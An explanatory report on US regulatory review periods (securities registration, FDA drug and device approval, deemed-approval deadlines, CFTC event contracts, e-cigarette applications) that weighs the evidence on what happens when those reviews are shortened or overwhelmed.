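| Year | SPAC IPOs | Money raised | Redemption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 59 | $12.1 billion | 53% |
| 2020 | 248 | $75.3 billion | 27% |
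| 2021 | 613 | $144.5 billion | 62% |
| 2022 | 86 | $12.1 billion | 88% |
| 2023 | 31 | $3.2 billion | 97% |
| 2024 | 57 | $8.7 billion | 98% |
| 2025 | 144 | $26.9 billion | 68% |

SPAC IPOs had already fallen from 298 in the first quarter of 2021 to 54 a year later when the SEC proposed the rules at the end of that quarter, so the rules did not cause the collapse. The recovery continued after they took effect, with 41 SPAC IPOs in the following half-year, up from 16 in the half-year before. If lighter regulation had been the main attraction of SPACs, the number should have fallen. However, the SEC's new leadership has been friendlier to SPACs since 2025, which may have offset some of the rules' effect.

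Better disclosure has not clearly protected shareholders who keep their shares through a SPAC merger. Ritter tracked 43 companies that merged with SPACs in 2025, and by the end of that year their shares were on average 57% below the $10 issue price.

The SPAC revival continued in 2026. Crowdfund Insider's *SPACS* (2026) reports that by mid-June, 103 Cayman Islands-based SPACs had listed in the United States, accounting for 61% of all American IPOs that year. Nasdaq has proposed higher listing requirements, which would favor larger SPACs, according to Free Writings' *Nasdaq Proposes Higher Initial Listing Requirements for SPACs*. In early December, SPACs were cutting their IPO plans by nearly $2 billion, which may be a sign of weakening demand, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Sputnik's *US Investors, Including Trump Associates, Cut IPO Plans by $2Bln* (2026).

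### The autumn when nobody was reviewing

During the 43-day US government shutdown that began on 1 October 2025, the SEC's computers still accepted registration statements, but the staff could not declare them effective. Companies could instead drop the delaying amendment and let their statements take effect automatically after 20 days.

MapLight, a Californian biotech company, used Section 8(a) on 6 October and had to state a fixed price. It was probably the first operating company to complete an IPO this way during a government shutdown, according to *IPO Prices After Registration Statement Effective Under 8(a)* (Ervine, 2025). MapLight warned investors that it might later have to correct its prospectus or abandon the offering, and that the SEC might issue a stop order.

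On 9 October, SEC staff made the route easier by saying they would not recommend enforcement against a company that left out its final price, according to Goodwin's *SEC Division of Corporation Finance Updates Guidance* (2025). Navan, which sells software for booking business travel, filed a price range the next day. It raised about $923 million at $25 a share and began trading on 30 October. In all, eight companies dropped the delaying amendment from their IPO filings, according to IFR's *US IPO market hacks the government shutdown*.

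Navan's shares fell 20% on their first day of trading (Temkin, 2025, *Navan IPO tumbles 20% after historic debut under SEC shutdown workaround*). In December the company announced that its quarterly sales and marketing costs had risen 39% and that its finance chief was leaving. The shares dropped to $12.90 and later as low as $9.20, according to *Navan Inc* by Glancy Law, a firm that represents investors. Shareholders have sued, alleging that Navan hid how much its growth depended on this spending, according to KSF, another such firm.

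The missing review is not to blame, because the disputed costs were for a quarter that ended on 31 October and officials could not have seen the full figures when Navan filed. Navan's lawyers had also worked with SEC staff to clear outstanding comments just before the shutdown, according to Cooley's *How Navan's IPO Stayed the Course* (2025). Ervine infers that MapLight also had few comments left to answer. Both companies had apparently been through most of the normal review, so their offerings do not show what happens when nobody reviews a company at all.

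Companies filed over 900 registration statements of all kinds during the shutdown (Morrison, 2025, *Corp Fin Publishes Post-Shutdown Guidance on Registration Statements*), but only a handful completed IPOs under the 20-day rule. Many companies also dropped their delaying amendments during the 2018–2019 shutdown, but many of them restored the amendments when the SEC reopened. Companies planning an IPO often prefer a review of several months to an unreviewed wait of 20 days, even when the law lets them choose. They may value the staff's questions as a check for mistakes, or they may fear a stop order.

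If no regulator reviews the filing, the 20-day wait still gives investors time to read the prospectus, and the company remains liable for false statements. But nobody with the power to demand an answer asks what the prospectus leaves out, so the wait protects investors only to the extent that they look for omissions themselves.

### Registering first and selling later

The shutdown hardly affected large listed companies, because many had already registered shares they might want to sell. This is called shelf registration, and the SEC adopted the original framework in 1983. A company files a short form, S-3, covering sales it may make over the next three years. When it wants to raise money, it files a few pages with the terms and sells at once.

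The largest companies, generally those with at least $700 million of shares in public hands, don't have to wait even on their first shelf registration, because it takes effect automatically when filed. Dorsey's *Government Shutdown on Public Reporting Companies* (2025) explains that these companies, and others with an effective shelf, could keep selling securities during the government shutdown while traditional IPOs stalled.

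The justification is that investors already know these companies from their annual and quarterly reports. A company currently needs 12 months of such reports and at least $75 million of publicly held shares to register an unlimited amount on a shelf, according to Loeb & Loeb's *How Will the SEC's Registered Offering Reform Proposal, if Adopted, Affect de-SPACs?* (2026).

Shelf registration lawfully moves the wait to a time when it barely affects the company. An AI-run company with a shelf registration in place could decide to sell shares and start the same afternoon. It could also sell small amounts every day at the market price, which is called an at-the-market offering. It would not need to wait for an official, but it would still need a bank to handle the sale and investors willing to buy.

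On 19 May 2026 the SEC proposed to open this route to far more companies. *The SEC's Proposal on Registered Offering Reform* (Juarez, Pinedo and colleagues, 2026) describes the change as potentially the most significant reform of public offerings in over 20 years. The proposal would drop the 12-month requirement and the $75 million minimum. About 74% of companies that file reports with the SEC could then use shelf registrations that take effect automatically, according to Cooley's *SEC Proposes Broad Expansion of Shelf Registration Access and Capital Markets Efficiencies* (2026).

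Critics object that less disclosure will damage investors' confidence, and that companies stay private mainly because the rules for private markets are too weak. The comment period ended on 27 July, and final rules are unlikely before 2027, according to White & Case's *SEC's Registered Offering Reform Proposal* (2026).

Under the SEC's proposed reform, a company could file a shelf registration straight after its IPO, subject to any lock-up, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cleary Discusses SEC's Proposed Registered Offering Reform* (2026). A lock-up is a promise to the underwriters not to sell more shares for a time, often 180 days. The lock-up would then be the main delay between a company's first sale and its next, and the underwriters can waive it. Companies that went public through a SPAC would also benefit immediately, but those that merged with another kind of shell would have to wait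 three years.

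## What does pre-market approval of drugs and devices achieve, and what happens when it is shortened?

Before a company can sell a new medicine, it has to find out whether the medicine works and what harm it does, whereas a company selling shares has to disclose what it already knows. Producing the evidence on a medicine takes years, and the official review that follows usually takes about one more. Plans to speed up approval can either reduce the evidence required or shorten the review, with very different results.

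### The gates for a new drug

An American drug maker faces its first FDA review before it tests a drug on people. It sends the agency its laboratory and animal results with a plan for the trial, then waits 30 days. If the FDA doesn't object, the trial may begin, though the agency can still stop it later.

Companies usually test a drug in three phases. In phase 1, researchers give it to 20 to 100 people to find a safe dose. In phase 2, they give it to up to several hundred patients to look for signs that it works. In phase 3, they typically compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients, often over one to four years. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. Review before sale suits drugs because so many fail and because no court can undo a death or a birth defect.

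The company then applies for approval. The FDA has up to 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review, a step it calls filing. It then aims to decide on approval within ten months, or six for drugs with priority status, according to FactCheck.org's *RFK Jr.'s Muddled Claims on Drug Approval Speed* (2026). If it misses that target, the company still cannot sell the drug.

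A standard review, including the filing step, takes about one of the seven to eight years that Amodei gives for the whole process. Cutting it to two months would shorten the process by only 11%. An AI-run drug company could write its application in an hour, but patients would still have to take the drug while doctors monitored them.

### The two routes for devices

The riskiest medical devices, such as pacemakers and heart valves, need full approval, normally based on a clinical trial. JenaValve, which Edwards tried to buy, won approval for its heart valve in March 2026 (Eglovitch, 2026, *This Week at FDA*).

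Most moderate-risk devices take an easier route called 510(k) clearance. The maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale (the predicate), which seldom requires a clinical trial. The FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting the time the maker takes to answer questions. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court noted that a full approval took the FDA about 1,200 hours of work and a clearance about 20. Many simple products, such as bandages, need neither approval nor clearance.

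### The 1962 law and the drug lag

Under a 1938 American law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying to the FDA unless the agency objected. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found the safety evidence inadequate and repeatedly returned the application as incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. The company withdrew its application in March 1962, after doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of children.

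The FDA reviewed drugs before they went on sale, but companies could hand out unapproved drugs for testing without its permission. The company seeking to sell thalidomide in the United States had supplied it to more than 1,000 American doctors. In 1962, Congress tightened the rules on testing, required companies to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe, and required FDA approval before sale, instead of allowing sales by default after 60 days.

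The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known criticism of that law in 1973. His counts, which Stanford University reproduces, show an average of 42 new chemical entities (drugs whose active ingredient nobody has sold before) a year in 1951–1962 and 16 in 1963–1970. To estimate what would have happened without the law, Peltzman built a model that closely fit the number of new drugs before 1962. It predicted 41 a year afterwards, according to *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020). He therefore estimated that the law reduced the number of new drugs by 25 a year.

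That estimate is probably too high, because a model fitted to the 1950s cannot account for other changes in the 1960s. The number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States by the end of the decade, but it also fell about threefold in Britain, which had no such law. If the causes at work in Britain also operated in America, the 1962 law roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug, and other causes roughly tripled it.

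Some of the missing drugs would also have been ineffective. The FDA had experts re-examine products that had entered the market before 1962, and by 1984 it had classed 1,051 of 3,443 (31%) as ineffective. If the same share applied to the drugs Peltzman counted as missing, about 17 of the 25 would have worked.

Losing 17 useful drugs a year would still do serious harm, and patients suffered some of it through delays. According to the Cato Institute's *Rx*, the FDA approved no new drugs for high blood pressure from 1963 to 1973, while new ones kept appearing in Britain. Economists call such a delay a drug lag. Officials have little reason to fear it, because patients who die for lack of a good drug usually can't be identified, unlike those injured by a bad one.

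### Faster reviews, paid for by companies

In the 1980s the average FDA drug review took two to three years. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge drug makers a fee for each application, and the agency promised in return to decide nearly all applications by a target date. It used the fees to hire reviewers. Typical approval times fell from 24.2 to 14.2 months between 1991 and 2002. *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* (Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues) attributes about two-thirds of the fall to the fee laws.

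Companies still had to run the same trials, so patients got drugs sooner without a formal cut in the evidence. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, used drug sales, review times and safety withdrawals to estimate that faster access saved 140,000–310,000 years of life. Their "extreme upper bound" for the harm was about 56,000 years lost, which assumes that the fee laws caused every withdrawal and that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody.

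Rather than counting lives saved, the researchers calculated an economic benefit of $14–31 billion and converted it into years of life, at what must have been $100,000 a year. That total includes $7–11 billion in gains to drug companies. Counting only the $7–20 billion that went to consumers gives 70,000–200,000 years, and the low end of that range is not far above the upper bound on the harm. The upper bound also leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on sale. Faster review still shows a net benefit, though a smaller one than in the headline figures.

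### Do deadlines make approvals less safe?

A deadline might also push officials to approve a drug before they have resolved their doubts about it. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before its deadlines with those it approved at other times. In their initial figures, 14% of the deadline drugs were later withdrawn for safety reasons or given a new "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, compared with 3% of the others.

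The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the numbers, and a senior official said the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter conceded that the team had missed four or five warnings but said the FDA had missed many too. The corrected figures were 15% of 88 deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

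Those percentages represent about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few disputed warnings can change the result substantially.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) revisited the question with more data. It first showed that deadlines affect when the FDA decides. Priority drugs still under review were about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month, when the deadline fell, as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the likelihood had dropped about twelvefold. Before the fee laws, approvals had not surged in the sixth month.

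Carpenter and colleagues then followed 337 new drugs, adjusting for the disease each one treated, its novelty and the maker's experience. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a new black-box warning were 3.3 times as high as for drugs approved at other times, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high. The researchers suspect that work suffers in the final stage of review, when officials and the company settle the label and plans for managing risk.

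The main alternative explanation is that reviewers finish easy cases early and argue over hard ones until time runs out, so the more dangerous drugs are approved near the deadline but not because of it. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reported in *Time Enough for Safety* that the link between deadlines and dangerous drugs was neither robust nor statistically significant after they corrected errors in the data and added other plausible causes. Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had signed the agency's 2008 letter, so both sides had already been involved in the dispute.

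Studies have firmly established that decisions bunch near their deadlines, but not that this harms patients. Either way, a regulator can limit the risk with little disruption by allowing a short extension when a serious question is still open. The FDA began adhering less strictly to the deadlines in 2008.

### Recalls of devices cleared by similarity

Devices raise more concern about missing evidence than about hurried officials. The FDA can clear a new device by comparing it with an older one, called a predicate, which may have been cleared the same way, and so on back to products that predate the 1976 device law. Brent Ardaugh and colleagues (2013) traced the ancestry of one metal hip implant, the DePuy ASR XL, through 95 earlier devices spanning five decades. The FDA cleared the implant in 2005 without a clinical trial. The maker recalled it in 2010, when surgeons were replacing about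 one in eight within five years.

Diana Zuckerman, Paul Brown and Steven Nissen (2011) examined 113 device recalls from 2005 to 2009 in which the FDA saw a risk of serious harm or death. Devices cleared because they were similar to existing ones accounted for 80 of the recalls (71%), and fully approved devices for 21 (19%). Most of the rest involved devices that were exempt from review.

These figures, which critics of the 510(k) route often cite, don't show that a cleared device is more likely to fail than a fully approved one. Jonathan Dubin and colleagues (2021) counted the devices as well as the recalls, and found that makers recalled 11% of the roughly 28,000 devices the FDA cleared in 2008–2017 and 27% of the 310 it fully approved. This doesn't show that full approval is useless, because fully approved devices are more complex and have riskier uses.

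A better test compares cleared devices with each other. Kushal Kadakia and colleagues (2023) found that a device was about six times as likely to face the most serious class of recall if its predicate, the earlier device its maker cited as equivalent, had faced one. The FDA could catch many bad devices without requiring a trial for each by refusing to accept predicates with a record of dangerous faults. The law currently lets makers rely on many such predicates.

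### What the faster routes give up

| Route | What it shortens | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Priority review | The review, from ten months to six | Staff time for other applications |
| Accelerated approval | The trials | Proof, before sale, that patients live longer or feel better |
| Emergency authorization | The trials and the review | Proof that the product works, since the law asks only that it "may be effective" |
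| National priority voucher | The review, to one or two months | Time for second thoughts, and a predictable order of work |

Accelerated approval began in 1992 and lets a company win approval based on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumor. The company must then run another trial to confirm that patients do better. Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff (2024) checked 46 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA approved this way from 2013 to 2017. After more than five years, companies had shown a clinical benefit for 43% of those uses.

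Some of the other 57% had trials that were unfinished or gave no clear answer, so not all of them failed. But once a drug is on sale, its maker has less reason to finish the confirming trial quickly. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, received accelerated approval in 2011. The confirming trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until April 2023. Since the end of 2022, the FDA has been able to require that the confirming trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, which gives the agency leverage while the company is still seeking approval.

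### The national priority vouchers

In June 2025 FDA commissioner Marty Makary announced vouchers under which the agency promises to review drugs that serve national priorities in one to two months. These priorities include public health crises and unmet medical needs, but also lower prices and domestic manufacturing. The evidence must meet the same standard as for any other drug, according to the FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* page. The agency saves time by talking to the company more often and reading parts of the application before the rest is ready. A council of senior officials also discusses each case with the reviewers.

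Makary and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. presented the early approvals as far faster than the usual year. They counted from filing, which leaves out up to 60 days of earlier official work. The table gives both counts, mostly from *RFK Jr.'s Muddled Claims on Drug Approval Speed*.

| Drug | Days from filing | Days from submission | What the FDA was reviewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernexeos (2026, voucher) | 44 | 104 | A wider use of a lung cancer drug already on sale |
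| Tec-Dara (2026, voucher) | 55 | 90 | A combination of two drugs already on sale |
| Foundayo (2026, voucher) | 50 | 71 | A new weight-loss pill from a well-studied class |
| Gleevec (2001) | Not stated | 72 | A new leukemia drug |
| Crixivan (1996) | Not stated | 42 | A new HIV drug |
| Average new drug application (2025) | 310 | 366 | All kinds |

The FDA had thus matched these speeds decades earlier for drugs it considered urgent. Several of the voucher drugs were also easy to review because doctors already knew a lot about them. The original review of Hernexeos, before it went on the market, took 235 days. Even counting from submission makes the program look slightly faster than it is, because companies hand over material during the 60 days or so before they apply.

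According to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026), the FDA had issued 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs that received them by November 2026, and the program saved eight months or more for several of those drugs. Eight months is a large gain for a patient with pancreatic cancer or a child with sickle cell disease.

Nobody can yet tell whether rushing the reviews made the drugs less safe, and 12 drugs may never be enough to settle it. Suppose, as in Carpenter's revised figures, that 5% of new drugs normally develop severe safety problems and that rushing raises the share to 15%. There would still be a 14% chance that none of the 12 drugs would develop such a problem. If rushing had no effect, there would be a 46% chance that at least one would. The Center for Science in the Public Interest (2026), a consumer group that opposes the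 vouchers, cites a finding that drugs on older fast routes had a 38% higher rate of safety changes to their labels. Those drugs mostly treat serious diseases, so part of the difference may come from the drugs themselves.

The clearer burdens fell on the FDA. Its dermatology division had to work on nothing but one voucher drug, bitopertin, and then asked for more time, according to press reports that the consumer group cites. The Associated Press found staff unsure which officials had the legal authority to approve voucher drugs. BioCentury's *Makary's priority pathway charts new territory linking regulatory decisions to national security* points out that staff who review the manufacturing and laboratory sections early will have wasted that work if the final trial fails.

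Vouchers also gave officials something valuable to hand out. Makary valued one at more than $100 million, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Hazards Ahead for FDA's Drug Review Process* (2026). Companies that had made pricing deals with the White House held 10 of the 22 vouchers. The consumer group could find no published reason for 13, and three went to psychedelic drugs six days after President Trump ordered the agency to favor them. None of this proves that the FDA approved a bad drug, but an official who can cut a year's wait at will has far more to bargain with than one who can end a merger wait a few weeks early.

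Makary left in May 2026, and the FDA has issued no vouchers since. Reuters reported in November that the agency had shelved the program, though the health department says it continues. Career scientists again control the timing for the nine drugs still in the program, according to McGovern.

### What happened in 2020

The Covid-19 pandemic led the FDA to shorten its gates in several ways within a single year, and the results differed sharply.

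On 16 March 2020 the FDA let companies sell antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection in the blood, without any review. A company only had to check its own test and notify the agency. Many inaccurate tests reached the market. On 4 May the FDA began requiring companies to apply for authorization and meet minimum standards of accuracy. It eventually removed more than 200 tests from its public list. Two FDA officials, Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, wrote in 2021 that the original policy was flawed.

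Small errors in such a test matter a great deal. Suppose 50 people in 1,000 have had the disease. A test that detects 90% of past infections and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else will give 45 correct positives and about 48 false ones. If it wrongly flags 15%, it will give about 143 false positives, and about three-quarters of the people who test positive will never have had the disease.

The FDA had made the opposite mistake a few weeks before. Until 29 February, laboratories generally needed authorization to use their own tests for current infections, and many of the government's test kits were faulty. The country lost weeks of testing when it most needed to know where the virus was. Officials can check a test's accuracy against stored samples in days, so a brief review would probably have avoided both failures.

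Authorizing hydroxychloroquine, an old malaria drug, before a large trial had tested it against COVID-19 gave doctors about ten weeks' early use of a drug that did not work. The FDA authorized it for some hospital patients on 28 March 2020, based on laboratory results and small, weak studies. Three days earlier, a British trial called RECOVERY had begun randomly assigning patients to the drug. By 5 June, the trial had found that it did not reduce deaths. Of 1,561 patients on hydroxychloroquine, 27% died within 28 days, compared with 25% of 3,155 who received the usual care. The FDA revoked the authorization on 15 June.

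The FDA also authorized the vaccines for emergency use, but on far better evidence. Pfizer and BioNTech began their main trial on 27 July and enrolled more than 43,000 people. By mid-November, 170 of them had fallen ill with Covid-19, and 162 of those had received the placebo. The companies applied on 20 November, and the FDA authorized their vaccine 21 days later. It authorized Moderna's 18 days after that company applied.

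The time savings came mostly from overlapping steps that companies normally do one after another. Pfizer merged the second and third phases of its trial. Manufacturers made millions of doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked, and the American government paid for many of them in advance. If the trials had failed, the loss would have been financial. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that the faster approval had "unprecedented net benefits".

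The size of the trials saved time too. If a trial needs *E* cases of a disease, has *N* people in its placebo group, and a share *λ* of them fall ill each month, it will last about

*E* ÷ (*N* × *λ*) months.

If a trial needs 160 cases and the monthly rate is 0.25%, a placebo group of 4,000 takes 16 months to produce them, while a group of 20,000 takes just over three because more people are observed at the same time.

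Effects that take years to appear will not appear sooner in a larger trial. The FDA asked for a median of two months' follow-up, which was too short to show that protection against infection would fade within the year. Detecting rare side effects, however, does require a larger trial. If none of 22,000 vaccinated people has a particular reaction, statisticians can be 95% confident only that it affects fewer than about one in 7,300. The vaccines caused heart inflammation in roughly one in 10,000 boys aged 16 and 17. A longer trial of the same size would almost certainly have missed this, and doctors found it only after millions of people had received the vaccine.

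Somebody can often shorten the wait for evidence by paying for more trial participants, or by investing early and accepting the loss if the investment fails. This works best when success is likely and delay would do a lot of harm. If companies built factories early for ordinary drugs with even odds in their last trial, about half the factories would be useless.

### Approving changes in advance

Regulators approve a drug on the assumption that it will stay the same, so a pill sold in its tenth year should match the one in the trial. Software, however, changes all the time. By 2025 the FDA had authorized more than 1,000 devices that use AI, most of them for reading medical images. Manufacturers can improve these devices by training them on new data, but they normally need to submit a new application for a change that could significantly affect safety or performance.

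In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a range of changes to a device in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The maker submits the plan with its original application. Under FDA guidance from December 2024, the plan lists the intended changes, sets out how the maker will train, test and release each new version, and assesses the benefits and risks. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the maker can release any version that fits it without another submission. A change outside the plan normally needs a new FDA review.

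A hypothetical program that looks for strokes in brain scans might have a plan that lets its maker retrain it for a new brand of scanner, provided each version still finds at least 90% of the strokes in a set of test scans. The plan could not let the maker turn it into a program for finding tumors, because that would be a new use. As with a shelf registration, the company waits once and can then act within hours.

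Such plans suit fast organizations better than a new wait for every change, but their effectiveness depends on how the regulator words the test. If each new version may be one percentage point worse than the last, ten updates can add up to a ten-point loss even though each complies with the plan. Comparing each version with the original prevents this.

Repeated testing is harder to control. Suppose that the test set contains 200 strokes and that a version finds only 88% of strokes in general use. It has a little over a one-in-five chance of reaching 90% on the test by luck. If a maker tries ten such versions with independent errors, the chance that at least one will pass is about nine in ten. AI agents could produce ten versions in an afternoon, while human engineers might take a year. The regulator would have to limit the number of attempts, or keep the test scans itself and supply new ones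 each time.

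## What happens when the regulator runs out of time?

A regulator that tests a maker's software can limit how many versions the maker submits, but most regulators have to accept every filing. If the staff can't read them all before the deadline, the outcome depends on how the law treats the regulator's silence. Legislators choose deemed approval, which treats silence as consent, so that officials can't block an act by ignoring it. How much this rule constrains officials depends largely on how easily they can pause the review period.

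### Three deadlines compared

If the European Commission misses its deadline in either phase of a merger review, EU law treats the merger as approved. The Commission has 25 working days for its first review, or 35 if the companies offer concessions or a member state asks to take over the case, according to Chambers. An in-depth investigation adds 90 working days, or up to 125 with extensions.

The Commission can usually avoid running out of time. Under the merger regulation, as reproduced by Better Regulation, the clock starts only once the Commission has complete information. Companies therefore show officials a draft first, and this stage can last many months in complex cases, according to Chambers. If a company later fails to answer a formal demand for information on time, the clock stops until it does.

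An American town has much less room to delay. Federal law requires it to approve a change to an existing cell tower that doesn't substantially alter the tower's size, and it has 60 days to check that the change qualifies. Unless the applicant agrees to wait, the town can pause the 60-day period only by saying within 30 days which documents are missing. If it hasn't decided by the deadline, the applicant can notify it in writing that the application counts as granted. For a new tower, the town normally has 150 days. If it misses that deadline, the company can sue but doesn't automatically get a permit.

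An application can also count as complete because the reviewer didn't respond in time. Under a US rule on utility poles, reproduced by CustomsMobile, a request to attach equipment is considered complete if the pole's owner doesn't respond within 10 business days. The owner therefore can't delay the work by ignoring the request so that the review period never starts.

American derivatives exchanges face the shortest wait. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as the price of wheat. Before 2000, an exchange needed approval from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) to list a new derivative. It can now self-certify the contract, declaring that it complies with the law, and open trading the next business day. Strictly speaking, this is notify-and-wait rather than deemed approval.

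| Rule | Deadline | Power to stop the clock | Effect of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU merger control | 25–35 working days, then 90–125 for an in-depth case | Strong, because time runs only with complete information | The merger counts as approved |
| Changes to existing US cell towers | 60 days | Limited to missing documents that the town lists within 30 days | The application counts as granted once the applicant gives notice |
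| New contracts on US derivatives exchanges | The next business day | Very narrow | Trading starts without an approval |

### Contracts that start trading the next day

CFTC's *Provisions Common to Registered Entities* (2024) gives an example in which the CFTC receives a certification before 8:15 a.m. on a Tuesday and trading can begin at 8:15 on Wednesday. CFTC staff can ask for more evidence, but the request doesn't delay the start. Under eCFR's *Listing products for trading by certification*, the CFTC can suspend a listing only while it pursues the exchange for a false certification or seeks to change the contract's terms. An exchange must generally give 10 business days' notice before changing its own rules, according to eCFR, and the CFTC can suspend the change.

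The system came under strain when exchanges began to list large numbers of event contracts. These typically pay $1 if something happens, such as a team winning a game, and nothing if it doesn't. According to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026), exchanges listed an average of five new event contracts a year between 2006 and 2020. The number rose to 131 in 2021, stayed near that level until 2024, and reached about 1,600 in 2025. Trading on these markets exceeded $25 billion that year.

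Meanwhile, the CFTC shrank from 726 employees in September 2024 to 631 a year later and 551 in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *CFTC’s Ex-Leaders Doubt It Can Juggle Crypto, Prediction Markets* (2026). The number of new event contracts per employee therefore rose about fourteenfold between 2024 and 2025, although most employees work on other things.

A 2010 law lets the CFTC ban an event contract that involves crime, terrorism, assassination, war or gaming if it finds the contract contrary to the public interest. The agency has 90 days to decide, and trading may continue in the meantime. In January 2025 the CFTC asked an exchange to suspend two sports contracts while it reviewed them. The exchange refused, and the CFTC never banned the contracts.

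The CFTC's new timetable for these reviews became public on 4 December 2026. According to EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026), a review must begin within 10 days of listing. The exchange receives the CFTC's concerns by day 15 and may answer by day 30. Staff may recommend a decision by day 60, the exchange may reply by day 70, and the commissioners may issue an order by day 90. If they issue no order by then, the contract can stay on the market.

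At the 2025 rate, exchanges list about 44 event contracts every ten days, so staff would have to pick out the troubling ones quickly. An order on day 90 would also come too late for a contract on next Sunday's game. In its June proposal for the new rule, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), the CFTC planned to review similar contracts as a group. But it concluded that the law doesn't let it ban a category of contracts before an exchange has submitted one.

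Exchanges group contracts too, which can hide how the contracts differ. In July 2026, CFTC staff told exchanges to stop submitting broad templates that cover many possible contracts in one certification, according to Markets Media's *CFTC Advises on Self-Certification of Event Contract Series* (2026).

Even a next-day wait requires the exchange to file first. Wilkins's *The US Government Just Issued a Stark Warning to Kalshi* (2026) reports that in November the CFTC warned Kalshi, a leading prediction market, of possible charges over dozens of products it had allegedly offered without notice. Kalshi called it a "procedural error involving the submission of a handful of contracts". The disputed products were weather contracts, and EconoTimes' *CFTC Examines Whether Kalshi Properly Notified It of Proposed Contracts* (2026) describes the inquiry as being about whether Kalshi gave proper notice.

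A shortage of staff doesn't fully explain the CFTC's silence. By June 2026 its current leadership had opened no public-interest reviews of event contracts, and the agency had sued states that tried to regulate sports contracts as gambling. If the agency didn't want reviews, more staff would not have led to more of them.

### Millions of e-cigarettes by one deadline

The FDA faced many more applications under a rule of prior approval. American law forbids the sale of a new tobacco product without the agency's authorization. The FDA extended this rule to e-cigarettes in August 2016, when many were already on sale, and a federal court later ordered their makers to apply by 9 September 2020. By then, more than 500 companies had applied for over 6.5 million products, according to FDA (2021). One company, JD Nova, accounted for about 4.5 million of them.

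The number of applications was so high because every variant needed its own. A company with 1,000 flavors, 20 nicotine strengths and ten bottle sizes would need 200,000 applications. Many of JD Nova's products had never been on sale, according to Filter's *Why the FDA Denied 4.5 Million Product Applications From One Vape Company*.

The FDA could not plausibly have hired enough staff to review every product. At 20 hours each, about as long as a simple device clearance took in the 1990s, the reviews would have required 130 million hours, or roughly 81,000 people working for a year.

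The FDA therefore looked for reasons to reject applications in bulk. In August 2021 it refused JD Nova's applications for 4.5 million products in one letter because they lacked an adequate environmental assessment. The law requires this assessment for each authorization, and staff could see it was missing without weighing any health evidence.

Flavored products that passed this check faced a second one. In an internal memo in July 2021, the FDA told reviewers to look in each application for a randomized trial or a study that followed users over time. If an application had neither, the FDA would probably deny it. The agency later dropped the memo and said it had also considered other evidence. It began the denials in August with about 55,000 products and had denied more than a million applications by the end of the year, according to Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025).

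By March 2023, the FDA had received applications for nearly 26 million products (FDA, 2023). About 17 million came from one company, and the FDA refused them in a single letter, again for missing environmental assessments. It had authorized 23 products, fewer than one in a million.

Premarket review was less strict than these figures make it look. The court had allowed existing products to stay on sale for up to a year while the FDA reviewed them, provided their makers applied on time. After September 2021, products still awaiting a decision were on sale unlawfully, but the FDA took no action against many of them. Juul, one of the best-known brands, was still in shops when the FDA authorized it in July 2025. The agency had denied its application in 2022, but a court and then the FDA itself put the denial on hold.

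Other sellers ignored the application process. The Associated Press found more than 9,000 e-cigarette products on sale in mid-2023, and unauthorized disposable devices made in China accounted for most of the increase since 2020. Selling these devices without FDA authorization was illegal, but the sales continued because the agency had too few people to both review applications and inspect shops.

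Two companies sued the FDA after it rejected their flavored e-cigarette liquids. They argued that the agency had led applicants to believe they didn't need long studies, then rejected them for not having any. A federal appeals court agreed and called this a "surprise switcheroo". On 2 April 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that part of the ruling in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion*. According to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA's Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes* (2025), the Court also held that a company can't claim a serious reliance interest in its belief that an agency will enforce the law leniently.

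The Supreme Court left the legality of one FDA shortcut unresolved. The agency had told companies that their plans for keeping the products away from children were important, then didn't read those plans, to save time. It argued that reading them would have changed nothing. According to SCOTUSblog's *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC*, the justices found that the appeals court had used the wrong standard to reject this argument, and they sent the case back. An agency can set a demanding test that most applicants fail, but it takes a legal risk if it skips material it told them to supply.

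### The merger surge of 2021

The FTC had no power to refuse mergers in bulk when filings surged. Companies reported 3,520 deals in fiscal 2021, about 80% more than the average of the previous five years. Second requests rose by only about a quarter, and deals that did not receive one could close after the 30-day waiting period.

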